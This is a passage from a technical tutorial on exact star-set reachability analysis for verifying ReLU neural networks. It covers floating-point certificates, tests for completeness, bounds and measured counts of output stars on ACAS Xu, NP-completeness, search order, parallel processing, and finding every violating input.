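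On star 00, the constraints α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 give α₁ ≤ 0, and the ideal multipliers are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the solver returns 0.4999 and 0.5. Then yC = (0.9999, −0.0001), the error is e = (0.0001, 0.0001), and the original box gives α₁ ≤ 0.0002. So z₃ = α₁ − 0.5 is at most −0.4998, which proves that neuron 3 is off even though the multipliers are inaccurate.

Setting r to zero turns the formula into a test for emptiness. If the right-hand side is negative, any point in the star would imply that 0 is less than 0, so the star is empty. For star 001, the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 on its three added constraints give −1. These multipliers are a certificate that anyone can check by hand, of the kind GLPK looks for when an LP is infeasible. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses certificates, in rational arithmetic, so that a checker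 does not have to rely on the verifier's floating-point computations.

The alternative is to compute with fractions from the start. Link does this with Z3, storing every number as a quotient of two integers of any size. This removes rounding errors, but Link notes that the integers can become large and slow the computation.

A weight stored in the common 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, and each layer multiplies the entries of V by more weights. By the sixth layer of an ACAS Xu network, an entry needs about 150 bits to be stored exactly. A corner of a predicate with five variables solves five equations. Its coordinates are quotients of sums of products of five such entries, so the numerator and denominator can each need more than 700 bits.

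Even if the analysis uses exact fractions, the network itself runs in floating point, so rounding errors may make its output differ slightly from the exact result. If an output star comes very close to the unsafe region without touching it, the running network could produce an unsafe output despite the proof.

### Tests to run

The sampling test from the worked layer catches mistakes that affect many inputs, but it can easily miss a single lost star. Star 101 covers 3.1% of the input square, so 100 random inputs all fall outside it about 4% of the time. A region that covers one ten-thousandth of the input set needs about 46,000 samples for a 99% chance of at least one hit, and deep networks can have far smaller regions.

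Samples should be random rather than on a grid, because grid points can fall on shared boundaries. The centre of the square, for example, lies on the boundaries of the regions for stars 110, 100, 010 and 000. A test that expects each input to belong to exactly one star would wrongly report an error there.

The program can check each star by taking the centre of the largest ball inside its predicate, running the network on the corresponding input, and comparing the resulting activation pattern and output with the star's. This finds stars with a wrong centre, basis matrix or pattern, but it cannot find missing stars.

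For a single layer, a check across the region boundaries finds those too. It takes a point in the middle of each side of a star's region, moves it slightly across that side and computes the pattern there. If the new point is still in the input set, the list must contain a star with that pattern. For star 000, crossing α₁ + α₂ = 0 leads to star 100, and crossing α₁ − α₂ = 0 leads to star 010. The input set is convex, so these steps connect all the regions that aren't flat. If the list has at least one star and no step leads to a missing pattern, the list is complete.

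Comparing the number of stars between programs is a quick check on a whole network. Antal and colleagues ran their general piecewise linear code and their ReLU code on 90 ACAS Xu instances and got the same numbers of stars, variables and verdicts. Both versions use the same star set library, so a mistake in that library could go unnoticed. Separate implementations give stronger evidence, and NNV and nnenum report the same number of paths for property 9 on network 3-3. The nnenum documentation uses this instance as its example, so it is a convenient first test for a new program.

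Star counts from different programs are comparable only if the programs treat empty and flat stars the same way. Repeating a run with the neurons in another order, a different solver or a tighter tolerance is also useful, because if the set of activation patterns changes, some decision depended on rounding.

A program can return the right number of stars and still compute the wrong outputs, for example if it does not project the centre in the last ReLU layer. When a program finds a violation, it should therefore run the actual network on the input it found. Antal and colleagues did this for the thermostat, with the room at 22 to 23 degrees and the heater already on. They drew an input from the set that their exact method had identified as unsafe, and the network returned 15, which kept the heater on when it should have been switched off.

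## How many stars come out

Each star that exact splitting returns is small. On an ACAS Xu network, none has more than five predicate variables or 310 constraints. The number of stars has no similarly low limit, and when the method runs out of time or memory, it is usually because there are too many stars.

### One star for each activation pattern

An activation pattern records which neurons are on (positive pre-activation) and which are off (zero or negative pre-activation). If the input set is not flat and the program finds each neuron's exact bounds on the current star before splitting it, the number of output stars equals the number of activation patterns that occur on the input set, not counting patterns that occur only on flat pieces.

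In a split where l < 0 < u, a star that isn't flat has interior points where the pre-activation is close to u and others where it is close to l. Both pieces therefore have an interior, and no output star is flat.

Inside an output star, away from its edges, every neuron stays in one state. Its pre-activation is a linear expression in α that never changes sign on the star. If the expression were zero at an interior point but not everywhere, moving one way from that point would make it positive and moving the opposite way would make it negative. So each star has a single pattern in its interior. Any two stars were separated at some split, where a neuron was on for one and off for the other, so their patterns differ. Together the stars cover the input set, so no pattern is missing. ∎

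*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a small network where the exception for flat pieces matters. The network has inputs x and y and no biases. The first layer has pre-activations x, y and −y, and outputs a, b and c. The second layer has pre-activations −a + b − c, b and c. Seven patterns occur, but two occur only on the line y = 0, where the neurons for y and −y are both off.

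On a square around the origin, exact splitting returns five stars. It cuts the square along x = 0 and then along y = 0, which makes the neuron for −y stable on all four quadrants. The second layer adds one more cut, along y = x in the quadrant where both inputs are positive.

The network's final output is a single number, and it follows the same formula, −y, on three of those five stars, so the function has only three linear pieces. Exact splitting counts patterns rather than formulas because it doesn't merge stars that share a formula. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, which can give different counts for the same network. The number of stars matches the number of what they call proper activation regions, which are non-flat sets of inputs that share a pattern.

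### Counting signs

A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, so it has at most 2ᴺ output stars. Tran and colleagues prove that checking a safety requirement therefore takes 2ᴺ final emptiness tests in the worst case. For an ACAS Xu network and property φ₃, that means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs, each with the 314 constraints worked out earlier. One such program is easy to solve, but no computer could solve all of them.

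This bound takes no account of geometry, so it is the same whether the network has one input or a thousand. With only one input, however, each neuron of the first layer changes sign at most once on the input interval, so fifty neurons can cut the interval into at most 51 pieces, far fewer than 2⁵⁰.

### One layer

The same reasoning works for any number of predicate variables. In the space of α, a neuron's boundary xᵢ = 0 is a hyperplane, which is a point with one variable, a line with two, and a plane with three. One layer produces as many stars as there are regions when these hyperplanes cut the predicate.

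Let R(n, m) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in m dimensions. Before the last hyperplane arrives, there are at most R(n − 1, m) regions. The new hyperplane cuts some of these in two, and each cut adds one region. To count the cuts, look at the new hyperplane itself. The older ones divide it into pieces, and each piece lies in a different region and cuts it. Since the hyperplane has m − 1 dimensions, there are at most R(n − 1, m − 1) such pieces. Hence

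R(n, m) = R(n − 1, m) + R(n − 1, m − 1),

with R(0, m) = 1 and R(n, 0) = 1. This is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

R(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. The argument also gives an upper bound when the hyperplanes cut a polytope instead of the whole space, because a hyperplane meets a convex set in a single convex piece.

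The worked layer had three neurons and two predicate variables. The formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 stars, which is how many the layer produced. The recurrence also matches the last step, where the third boundary crossed three of the four triangles.

For a layer of 50 neurons, the largest possible number of stars grows with the number of predicate variables as follows.

| Predicate variables m | Largest number of stars |
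|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 or more | 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

With five variables and 50 neurons, as in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, the bound is about 475 million times smaller than 2⁵⁰. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to nᵐ/m!, so doubling the width of a layer with five variables multiplies it by about 32. When m is at least n, the sum includes every C(n, j) and equals 2ⁿ, so the geometry no longer lowers the bound.

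Only unstable neurons need to be counted, since the boundary of a stable neuron does not cross the interior of the star. If ten of the 50 neurons are unstable and there are five predicate variables, the layer produces at most 638 stars. The true number can be smaller because boundaries may be parallel or cross outside the input set.

### Several layers

In the second layer, each star has its own centre and basis matrix, so the same neuron gives a different constraint on each. Across the input set, the neuron's boundary is flat within each first-layer region and can bend where it crosses into another.

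A figure in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network with two inputs whose three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer neuron bends at each line it crosses and forms a closed ring through six of the seven regions, while a straight line could cross at most four. The ring splits each of those six regions in two, which brings the total to 13.

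Every star that enters a layer of n neurons still has m predicate variables, so the layer can cut it into at most R(n, m) pieces. L such layers therefore produce at most R(n, m)ᴸ stars. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states the same bound as n⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ᵈ, up to a constant factor, for d inputs and l layers including the output layer. For the six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, the bound is 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too large to guarantee that the computation is practical.

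Gaines and Bi prove that, except for special choices of weights, the regions of the input space have at most 2d sides on average, where d is the number of inputs. This limit does not depend on the network's depth. With five inputs it is ten sides, but a star can have 310 constraints, so most constraints on a typical star deep in the network are redundant. In the worked layer, the seven input regions have 24 sides in total, an average of about 3.4, which is below the limit of four.

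### A network that doubles the count at every layer

The multi-layer bound grows exponentially with depth, and some networks really do behave this way. Consider the map

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1. Up to 0.5, only the first term is active, so f(x) = 2x rises from 0 to 1. Beyond 0.5, f(x) = 2x − 4(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x, which falls back to 0. The map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half, so that each half of the input covers the whole interval from 0 to 1.

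One layer with two neurons computes f, and repeating that layer L times composes f with itself. The neuron with pre-activation x is always stable because x is never negative, but the neuron with pre-activation x − 0.5 is unstable on every star.

The input star is x = α, where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first layer splits it at α = 0.5, and the next layer receives 2α from the left piece and 2 − 2α from the right. Both values run from 0 to 1, so the second layer splits both stars, at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. The output on each of the four new stars also runs from 0 to 1, so the third layer splits all four.

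After L layers there are 2ᴸ stars, each from an input interval of length 1/2ᴸ. Twenty layers have 40 neurons, 20 of them unstable, and produce 1,048,576 stars from one input set. If the same 20 unstable neurons were in a single layer, they could produce at most 21 stars.

The reachable set is still simple. After the weights 2 and −4 combine the last two neurons, each of the million stars is the interval from 0 to 1. The stars differ only in the inputs they come from.

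The doubling also depends on the weights. If they are 1 and −2 instead of 2 and −4, the map rises only to 0.5 before it falls back to 0. In the next layer, x − 0.5 is never positive, so that neuron is always off and causes no split. The network then produces two stars at any depth.

### What typical networks do

How close do ordinary networks come to the worst case? Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights and biases. For a cube of inputs that isn't too small, in a network with d inputs and N neurons, where N is at least d, they prove that the average number of activation patterns is at most

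(volume of the cube) × (TN)ᵈ / d!

The constant T depends on how steeply the pre-activations vary with the input and how closely the biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. Apart from T and the volume, the formula matches the approximate bound for a single layer containing all N neurons.

Their explanation is easiest to follow with one input, where a neuron starts a new region each time its pre-activation crosses zero. The pre-activation crosses zero many times only if it swings up and down over a wide range, or if the bias falls exactly where smaller swings overlap. The folding network's weights are designed to produce these crossings, but random weights rarely do.

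The theorem covers trained networks only if their gradients and biases stay within its limits, which nobody can guarantee in advance. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted patterns during training. Their method is essentially exact splitting, except that they check the corners of each region for sign changes instead of solving linear programs.

One experiment used networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons. The bound R(32, 2)³ allows about 148 million regions, but the networks began training with about 96²/2 = 4,608, the estimate for a single layer of 96 neurons. Hanin and Rolnick then trained them to memorize random labels for random points, a task that favors complicated functions, and the count rose only by a small constant factor. For networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they counted regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space and again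 found about N²/2 for N neurons, with little change during training.

*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports a similar gap. These are its estimates for networks with 128 neurons per layer, averaged over five random seeds:

| Layers | Estimated regions | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,399 | 6.61 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 6,136 | 5.37 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | about 7,060 | 4.36 × 10¹⁵ |

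Going from two layers to four multiplies the maximum by about 66 million, but the estimated count by only 1.6.

The typical number of regions still grows like Nᵈ, so it becomes enormous when there are many inputs. If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound of 2ᴺ times the volume of the cube. In 2026, Gaines and Bi still described computing all the regions as intractable for most networks.

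### Smaller input sets

A verification problem usually concerns a small part of the input space, and fewer boundaries cross a smaller set. In Hanin and Rolnick's formula, the average is proportional to the cube's volume. Halving every side therefore divides the bound by 2⁵ = 32 with five inputs and by about a million with 20, as long as the cube stays above the theorem's minimum size.

The actual count for one network falls less smoothly, because it depends on where the boundaries are. In the worked layer, with pre-activations x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − 0.5, shrinking the square from [−1, 1]² to [−0.5, 0.5]² makes neuron 3 stable and reduces the number of stars from seven to four. Shrinking it further around the origin leaves the count at four, since the other two boundaries cross there and every such square contains parts of all four regions. A square of half-width 0.2 around (0.8, 0) touches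 no boundary and all three neurons are on, so the layer returns one star.

Even a small input set can be split into many stars if it surrounds a point where many boundaries meet, though a set that lies entirely inside one region needs no split.

For image inputs, the number of stars can grow quickly as the input set grows. Tran and colleagues tested an MNIST network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, less than half the size of an ACAS Xu network. They took an image of the digit one and let all 784 normalized pixel values vary by up to δ. With the exact method, they proved that the classification could not change for δ = 0.0058, but for larger values of δ the stars no longer fitted in memory.

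The number of inputs explains much of this. With 784 predicate variables and at most 140 neurons in a layer, R(n, m) is 2ⁿ, so the geometry of the layer imposes no limit below that. Only the small size of the input set keeps the number of stars down. Bak and colleagues found the same with larger image networks, which had thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. Their exact method succeeded when the perturbation was small enough, but the number of paths soon became too large.

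### Counts on ACAS Xu

Bak and colleagues call each output star a path because it corresponds to one sequence of signs through the network. The next table compares the published counts for ACAS Xu with the bounds. Tran and colleagues report the count for network 2-8, and Bak and colleagues report the other three.

| Bound or measurement | Number of stars |
|---|---|
| All sign combinations, 2³⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
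| Six layers of 50 neurons, R(50, 5)⁶ | about 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| One layer of 300 neurons, R(300, 5) | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Property 7, network 1-9 | hundreds of millions before the search stopped |
| Property 2, network 4-2 | 484,555 |
| Property 9, network 3-3 | 338,600 |
| Variant of property 3, network 2-8 | 421 |

If every unstable neuron split every star, 19 unstable neurons would produce more than 484,555 stars. The network has 300 neurons, so most of them must be stable on most stars, as the counts of linear programs also suggested.

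The variant of property 3 keeps the original, narrow input set but changes the output requirement. An output is now unacceptable if "clear of conflict" scores at least 15.8 and "strong right" at most 15.09. Of the 421 stars, 60 contain such outputs. Together their predicates describe every input that violates the requirement.

Property 7 is at the other extreme, since its input set is the whole input space. Bak and colleagues explored hundreds of millions of paths before they found a violation and stopped, so the full number must be larger. Property 7 is the case to compare with R(300, 5), about 20 billion, which Hanin and Rolnick's argument predicts for the whole space. That prediction is a heuristic, and a particular network can exceed it. The measured count is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it closely.

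These four counts come from four different networks, so more than the size of the input set varies between them. The counts also can't be carried over to other kinds of network, because all four networks have five inputs, the case in which the geometric bounds are most favourable.

### What NP-completeness means here

Papers on exact verification often mention that reachability is NP-complete. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any allowed input leads to an output in a given set, such as the set of unacceptable outputs. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both halves of that proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

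The first half shows that the problem is in NP, meaning that whenever the answer is yes, there is a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the certificate, which takes one bit per neuron. The original proof set no limit on the number of digits needed to write the input that produces the unacceptable output, so that input might be too long to serve as a certificate. Fixing the activation pattern makes every ReLU linear, so a single linear program can decide whether some input with that pattern gives an unacceptable output. In exact splitting, the certificate identifies one output star, and checking it means running the final emptiness test on that star.

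The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula, which consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Some neurons compute whether each clause is true, and the output condition requires every clause to be true.

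The inputs also have to be forced to 0 or 1, since a value such as 0.4 means nothing in the formula. The original proof used a small group of neurons that was supposed to reject values in between but in fact let many of them through. Sälzer and Lange use

z = ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5.

This equals −x below 0.5 and x − 1 above it, so for x between 0 and 1, requiring z = 0 leaves only the values 0 and 1.

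For each input of such a network, exact splitting cuts every current star in two at the boundary x = 0.5. A formula with 50 variables therefore yields 2⁵⁰ stars, in effect one for each assignment, before the program processes any clauses.

NP-completeness implies that no algorithm can answer every reachability question in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most researchers think is false. This applies to all exact verifiers, whether or not they use stars. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that such networks are hard to verify on any input set that contains a small ball, so the hardness doesn't depend on an oddly shaped input set.

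However, this describes the worst case over all networks, and a particular network may not need exponential time. For example, the network of 300 neurons that produced 421 stars did not need it on that input set.

The list of stars can be exponentially long even when the verification question is easy, so NP-completeness doesn't explain its length. In the folding network, each layer maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so it is easy to decide whether the output can exceed 1. Exact splitting still produces 2ᴸ stars, and writing them all down would take exponential time even if P were equal to NP. A verifier that only has to answer one question about the output may be able to avoid computing the full list.

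To prove that a network is safe, exact splitting has to go through every star. One star is enough to prove that a network is unsafe, so the search can stop early if it finds such a star.

### When the number of inputs is fixed

The translation from 3-SAT needs one input for each variable. If the number of inputs is fixed, a network with a single hidden layer of n neurons has at most R(n, m) patterns, which is polynomial in n. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this bound to prove that such a network can be verified in time polynomial in n. The algorithm lists the regions and solves one linear program for each region and each output constraint.

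Splitting neuron by neuron finds the regions without trying all 2ⁿ patterns. With exact bounds on the current star, every star has at least one descendant in the final list, so the number of stars never falls. If the final list has K stars, the program therefore tests at most K stars at each neuron. Each test solves two linear programs, so N neurons require at most 2NK linear programs. For property 9 on network 3-3, that limit is about 203 million, before any of the shortcuts. The work is polynomial in the number of final stars, so any exponential growth has to come from K.

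For deeper networks, the bound n⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ᵈ is polynomial in n only if both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. Even then, it can still grow quickly. With five inputs and six hidden layers, the exponent is 30, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies the bound by more than a billion.

Froese and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove these exponents altogether, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with v variables takes time exponential in v. The exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. In this sense, listing the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

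Sälzer and Lange point out that it also becomes polynomial if the number of ReLUs is fixed, even if everything else grows. A network with 20 ReLUs has at most 1,048,576 patterns, however many inputs it has, and each pattern requires solving one linear program.

### Predicting the count

Knowing the number of stars before starting a long computation would be useful, but computing it exactly is hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is #P-hard even for one hidden layer. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, which is believed to be harder than finding one.

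Counting the sign patterns that a layer can produce is #P-hard even when each neuron computes only the difference between two inputs. Such a layer can be drawn as a graph with a node for each input and an edge for each neuron, joining the two inputs it compares. The sign of the difference directs the edge from the larger input to the smaller. The possible patterns are the ways to direct all the edges without creating a cycle, since no number can be larger than itself. For a triangle, the pre-activations are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃, and six of the eight sign combinations are possible. The boundaries between patterns all pass through the origin, so restricting the inputs to a box around it leaves the count unchanged.

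According to Stargalla and colleagues, no known polynomial-time method approximates the count for one hidden layer even to within a polynomial factor.

A lower bound on the number of stars is much easier to get. A program can run the network on random inputs from the set and count the distinct activation patterns. If almost every input gives a new pattern, the full number must be far larger than the sample. In the folding network with 20 layers, for example, 10,000 random inputs would give about 9,950 different patterns. Once nearly all inputs repeat earlier patterns, the program has probably found the regions that fill most of the input set, although any number of very small regions may remain.

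## Running the method through a whole network

The output stars of one layer are the input stars of the next, so a program handles a whole network by repeating the layer step. The last layer usually has weights and biases but no ReLU, so it needs no splits. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) defines networks without a final ReLU, but the pseudocode by Bak and colleagues applies a ReLU after every layer. Code that follows this pseudocode would turn negative outputs into zeros. On ACAS Xu, which picks the advisory with the lowest score, several advisories could then tie at zero.

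The program also has to choose which star to process next. The order affects how much memory the program needs and how soon it finds a violation, but not the final list of stars or the number of splits. Each split adds one star, so if no piece is empty, K final stars take K − 1 splits in any order.

### Layer by layer or one path at a time

The 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues processes every star in a layer before starting the next. The program by Bak and colleagues instead keeps a waiting list. Each entry holds a star, the number of the layer it has reached and the next neuron to process. The program removes one entry, applies the one-neuron step and puts the resulting star or stars back. When a star has passed the last layer, the program checks it against the unsafe set and stops if the two intersect. If the list becomes empty, the network is safe.

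If the program always takes the entry that has made the least progress through the network, it searches breadth-first, which is close to working layer by layer. If it takes the entry that has made the most progress, it searches depth-first, following one star to the output before going back to the piece it left behind most recently.

Suppose an output of the worked three-neuron layer is unsafe if y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.6. If a depth-first search takes the positive piece first, it splits at neurons 1, 2 and 3 and reaches star 111. This star contains the unsafe output (0, 2, 0.5), so the search ends after three neuron tests, with three pieces still on the waiting list. A breadth-first search makes all seven neuron tests before it checks any output.

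Taking the negative piece first is slower here because the depth-first search finishes stars 000 and 010, both safe, before it reaches 011 and finds a violation.

The two orders also use different amounts of memory. In a depth-first search, each split on the current path leaves one piece waiting, so the list can't hold more stars than the network has neurons. An ACAS Xu star has at most 300 numbers in c and V and 310 constraints of six numbers each, which take up about 17 kilobytes, so 300 stars need about 5 megabytes. A breadth-first search eventually holds all the stars at once. For property 2 on network 4-2, with 484,555 stars, that could take as much as 8 gigabytes, though stars with fewer constraints take up less.

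If the folding network from the previous section has 20 layers, a breadth-first search ends up with 1,048,576 stars in memory, while a depth-first search never has more than 20 waiting.

Depth-first search saves this memory only if the program discards each output star after checking it, or writes it to disk. A program that has to return the whole reachable set must store every output star somewhere. Depth-first search would have kept Tran and colleagues from running out of memory on their network for handwritten digits, but it wouldn't have reduced the number of stars to process.

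Bak and colleagues compared breadth-first and depth-first search on their 180 ACAS Xu instances, with 10 minutes per instance. Breadth-first search finished 90 instances and depth-first search finished 124 (their text rounds this to 120). The 34 additional instances are all violations of property 2, for which breadth-first search finished no instances.

The search order hardly mattered on safe instances, as expected, since every star has to be processed either way. Property 3 on network 1-1 took 561 seconds breadth-first and 526 depth-first. On network 1-3, breadth-first was slightly faster, at 143 seconds against 147.

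The time a depth-first search takes to find a violation depends partly on luck. For property 2, it took 0.7 seconds on network 2-2, nearly all of it startup time, but 506 seconds on network 2-7. Consecutive stars in a depth-first search share their early signs, so they tend to come from the same part of the input set. If that part contains no violations, the search can take a long time to reach one that does. This may be why even the fully optimized program, running on 12 threads, took 5,948 seconds to find a violation of property 7.

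### Sharing the stars among processors

Because stars never interact, different processor cores can work on them at the same time. Tran and colleagues do this with a parallel loop over the stars that enter each layer. The loop is simple to write but leaves some cores idle. The first layer receives a single star, so only one core has work. At the end of every later layer, the cores that finish early wait for the slowest.

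For property 3 on network 2-8, this idle time was small with ten cores, which reduced the running time from 790 seconds on one core to 80. Increasing from 10 to 90 cores reduced it only to 31 seconds, a further speedup of 2.6 times. The network produces 421 stars on this input set and fewer in the earlier layers, so there were probably too few stars to keep 90 cores busy.

(The absolute times are out of date. In the tests by Bak and colleagues a year later, NNV's exact mode finished this instance in 2 seconds on a laptop.)

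Dividing the stars among the cores once, at the start, wouldn't work well either, because nobody knows in advance how many pieces a star will produce. One core might get a star that never splits again and another a star that splits into thousands. Bak and colleagues use work stealing instead. Each thread runs the usual loop on its own waiting list and from time to time posts the list's length in shared memory. If one thread's list is empty, the others move some of their stars to a shared queue, where the idle thread can pick them up.

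Bak and colleagues don't specify which stars a thread gives to another thread. The oldest star on its list is a sensible choice, since it has the most neurons left to process and will probably keep the other thread busy longest.

On property 2 with network 4-2, a single thread on the laptop took 655 seconds to process the 484,555 stars, or about 1.4 milliseconds per star. A server with 48 cores took about 15 seconds. Part of that gain comes from the server's faster processors, but on both machines, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the run time, up to the number of physical cores. Even with all physical cores in use, the threads spent about 90% of their time processing stars rather than coordinating.

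On unsafe instances, the gain can be much larger or smaller than the number of cores. These are times in seconds for property 2 on the six-core laptop, with all the optimizations switched on:

| Network | Result | One thread | Twelve threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-2 | Safe | 597 | 125 |
| 2-9 | Unsafe | 94 | 2 |
| 5-9 | Unsafe | 61 | 1 |
| 1-3 | Unsafe | 26 | 21 |
| 3-6 | Unsafe | 2 | 5 |

The safe instance ran almost five times as fast in parallel, which is reasonable for six cores. Network 2-9 ran 47 times as fast. The twelve threads start in different parts of the input set, and one evidently began near a violation that the single thread reached only after a long search. On network 3-6, the single thread was already close to a violation, and the parallel version took longer because it searched in a different order.

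Adding cores can't keep up with exponential growth in the number of stars. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) reports a running time that grows linearly with the number of regions, and finds parallel computation essential for anything beyond toy networks. But if six more neurons split every star, there are 64 times as many stars, while 48 cores give at most a 48-fold speedup over one.

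NNV can also divide the exact method's stars among cores, but it uses one core by default. According to *Verification Methods*, a guide in NNV's documentation, the user has to raise the `numCores` setting to use more.

### Checking a requirement and finding every violation

After the last layer, the program intersects each star ⟨c, V, P⟩ with the unsafe set. If the unsafe outputs are those with Hy ≤ g, this adds the constraints HVα ≤ g − Hc to P. The network is safe if no star has an α that satisfies both P and these constraints.

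In the three-neuron example, the unsafe outputs satisfy −y₁ − y₂ ≤ −1.6, so H = (−1, −1, 0) and g = −1.6. On star 111, the first two rows of V are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so HV = (−2, 0). The new constraint is −2α₁ ≤ −1.6, or α₁ ≥ 0.8. The table gives the result for all seven stars.

| Star | y₁ + y₂ | Largest value | Corners of the violating input region | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2α₁ | 2 | (0.8, −0.8), (1, −1), (1, 1), (0.8, 0.8) | 0.36 |
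| 110 | 2α₁ | 1 | None | 0 |
| 101 | α₁ + α₂ | 2 | (0.8, 0.8), (1, 1), (0.6, 1) | 0.04 |
| 100 | α₁ + α₂ | 1.5 | None | 0 |
| 011 | α₁ − α₂ | 2 | (0.8, −0.8), (0.6, −1), (1, −1) | 0.04 |
| 010 | α₁ − α₂ | 1.5 | None | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

On star 000, the added constraint is 0 ≤ −1.6, which no α satisfies. Code that deletes all-zero rows to save space has to check the right-hand side first, or it would delete this row and report the star as unsafe.

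Three stars violate the requirement. In this example α is the input, so the table already lists the inputs responsible. In general, the program has to compute those inputs as c + Vα, using the input star's centre c and basis matrix V.

Tran and colleagues prove that the input regions found this way contain exactly the violating inputs. If an input gives an unsafe output, that output lies in some output star, and the input's α satisfies that star's extended predicate. Conversely, every α that satisfies an extended predicate corresponds to an input in the original set that gives an unsafe output.

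Together, the three regions form a bracket along the right-hand edge of the square, with its two ends pointing left. Their total area is 0.44, or 11% of the square. The set isn't convex, so no single list of linear constraints on the inputs could describe it. It contains (0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1) but not their midpoint, (0.6, 0), where y₁ + y₂ is only 1.2.

A violation this common is easy to find without star sets, since a hundred random inputs would all miss it only about once in 100,000 tries. NNV's guide recommends trying random inputs first and computing the reachable set only if none of them violates the requirement. Bak's nnenum can also use adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that break the requirement. Neither random testing nor adversarial attacks can prove that a network is safe or show that all the violations have been found.

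To find the complete set of violating inputs, the program has to check every star instead of stopping at the first violation. In the variant of property 3 on network 2-8, 60 of the 421 stars contain unsafe outputs. Tran and colleagues built the complete set for this case in 0.99 seconds, not counting the time to compute the 421 stars. They suggest retraining the network on examples from such sets.

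Keeping the stars also saves time when several requirements apply to the same input set. In the ACAS Xu tests by Tran and colleagues, computing the reachable set took about 95% of the verification time on average, and checking it took the rest. A second requirement would need only another round of checks. A depth-first program that has discarded its stars would have to recompute them. As a compromise, it could keep each star's activation pattern, which takes 300 bits for ACAS Xu, and rebuild the star from the weights when needed.

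The program has to treat conditions joined by "and" differently from those joined by "or". Property 3 is violated when four inequalities hold together, so they all go into a single test. If a requirement instead said that "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score, any one of the other four scores could violate it by being lower, so each star would need up to four separate tests. A single test with all four inequalities would find only the outputs where every other score is lower, and the program could report an unsafe network as safe. The same distinction applies to inputs. Property 6 allows inputs from either of two boxes, and Bak and colleagues ran them as separate problems.

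NNV's check takes the unsafe region as input, not the safe one. If given the safe region, it would report a violation whenever any output was safe.

### Moving from region to region

Splitting starts with the whole input set and cuts it into smaller pieces. Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), the algorithm by Vincent and Schwager, finds the same pieces by starting inside one of them and crossing its sides into the neighbouring ones. It works as follows:

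1. Run the network on any input in the set and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the linear inequality that each neuron's sign places on the input.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities with linear programs. Those that remain are the sides of the region.
4. For each side that isn't on the border of the input set, work out the pattern beyond it. Add the pattern to a working list unless it is already there or the program has already visited it.
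5. Take the next pattern from the list and go back to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

The region's inequalities can serve as the predicate of a star, and the affine map for the region's activation pattern gives the star's c and V. The rest of the analysis is unchanged.

In the three-neuron example, the input (0.6, 0.2) has the pattern 111. Its region has four sides. One lies on the border of the square, and the others belong to neurons 1, 2 and 3, so crossing them leads to 011, 101 and 110. From there the program reaches 100 and 010, and then 000. The regions share nine sides, and the program crosses each in both directions, making 18 crossings. Six lead to new regions, and the other 12 lead to regions the program has already found.

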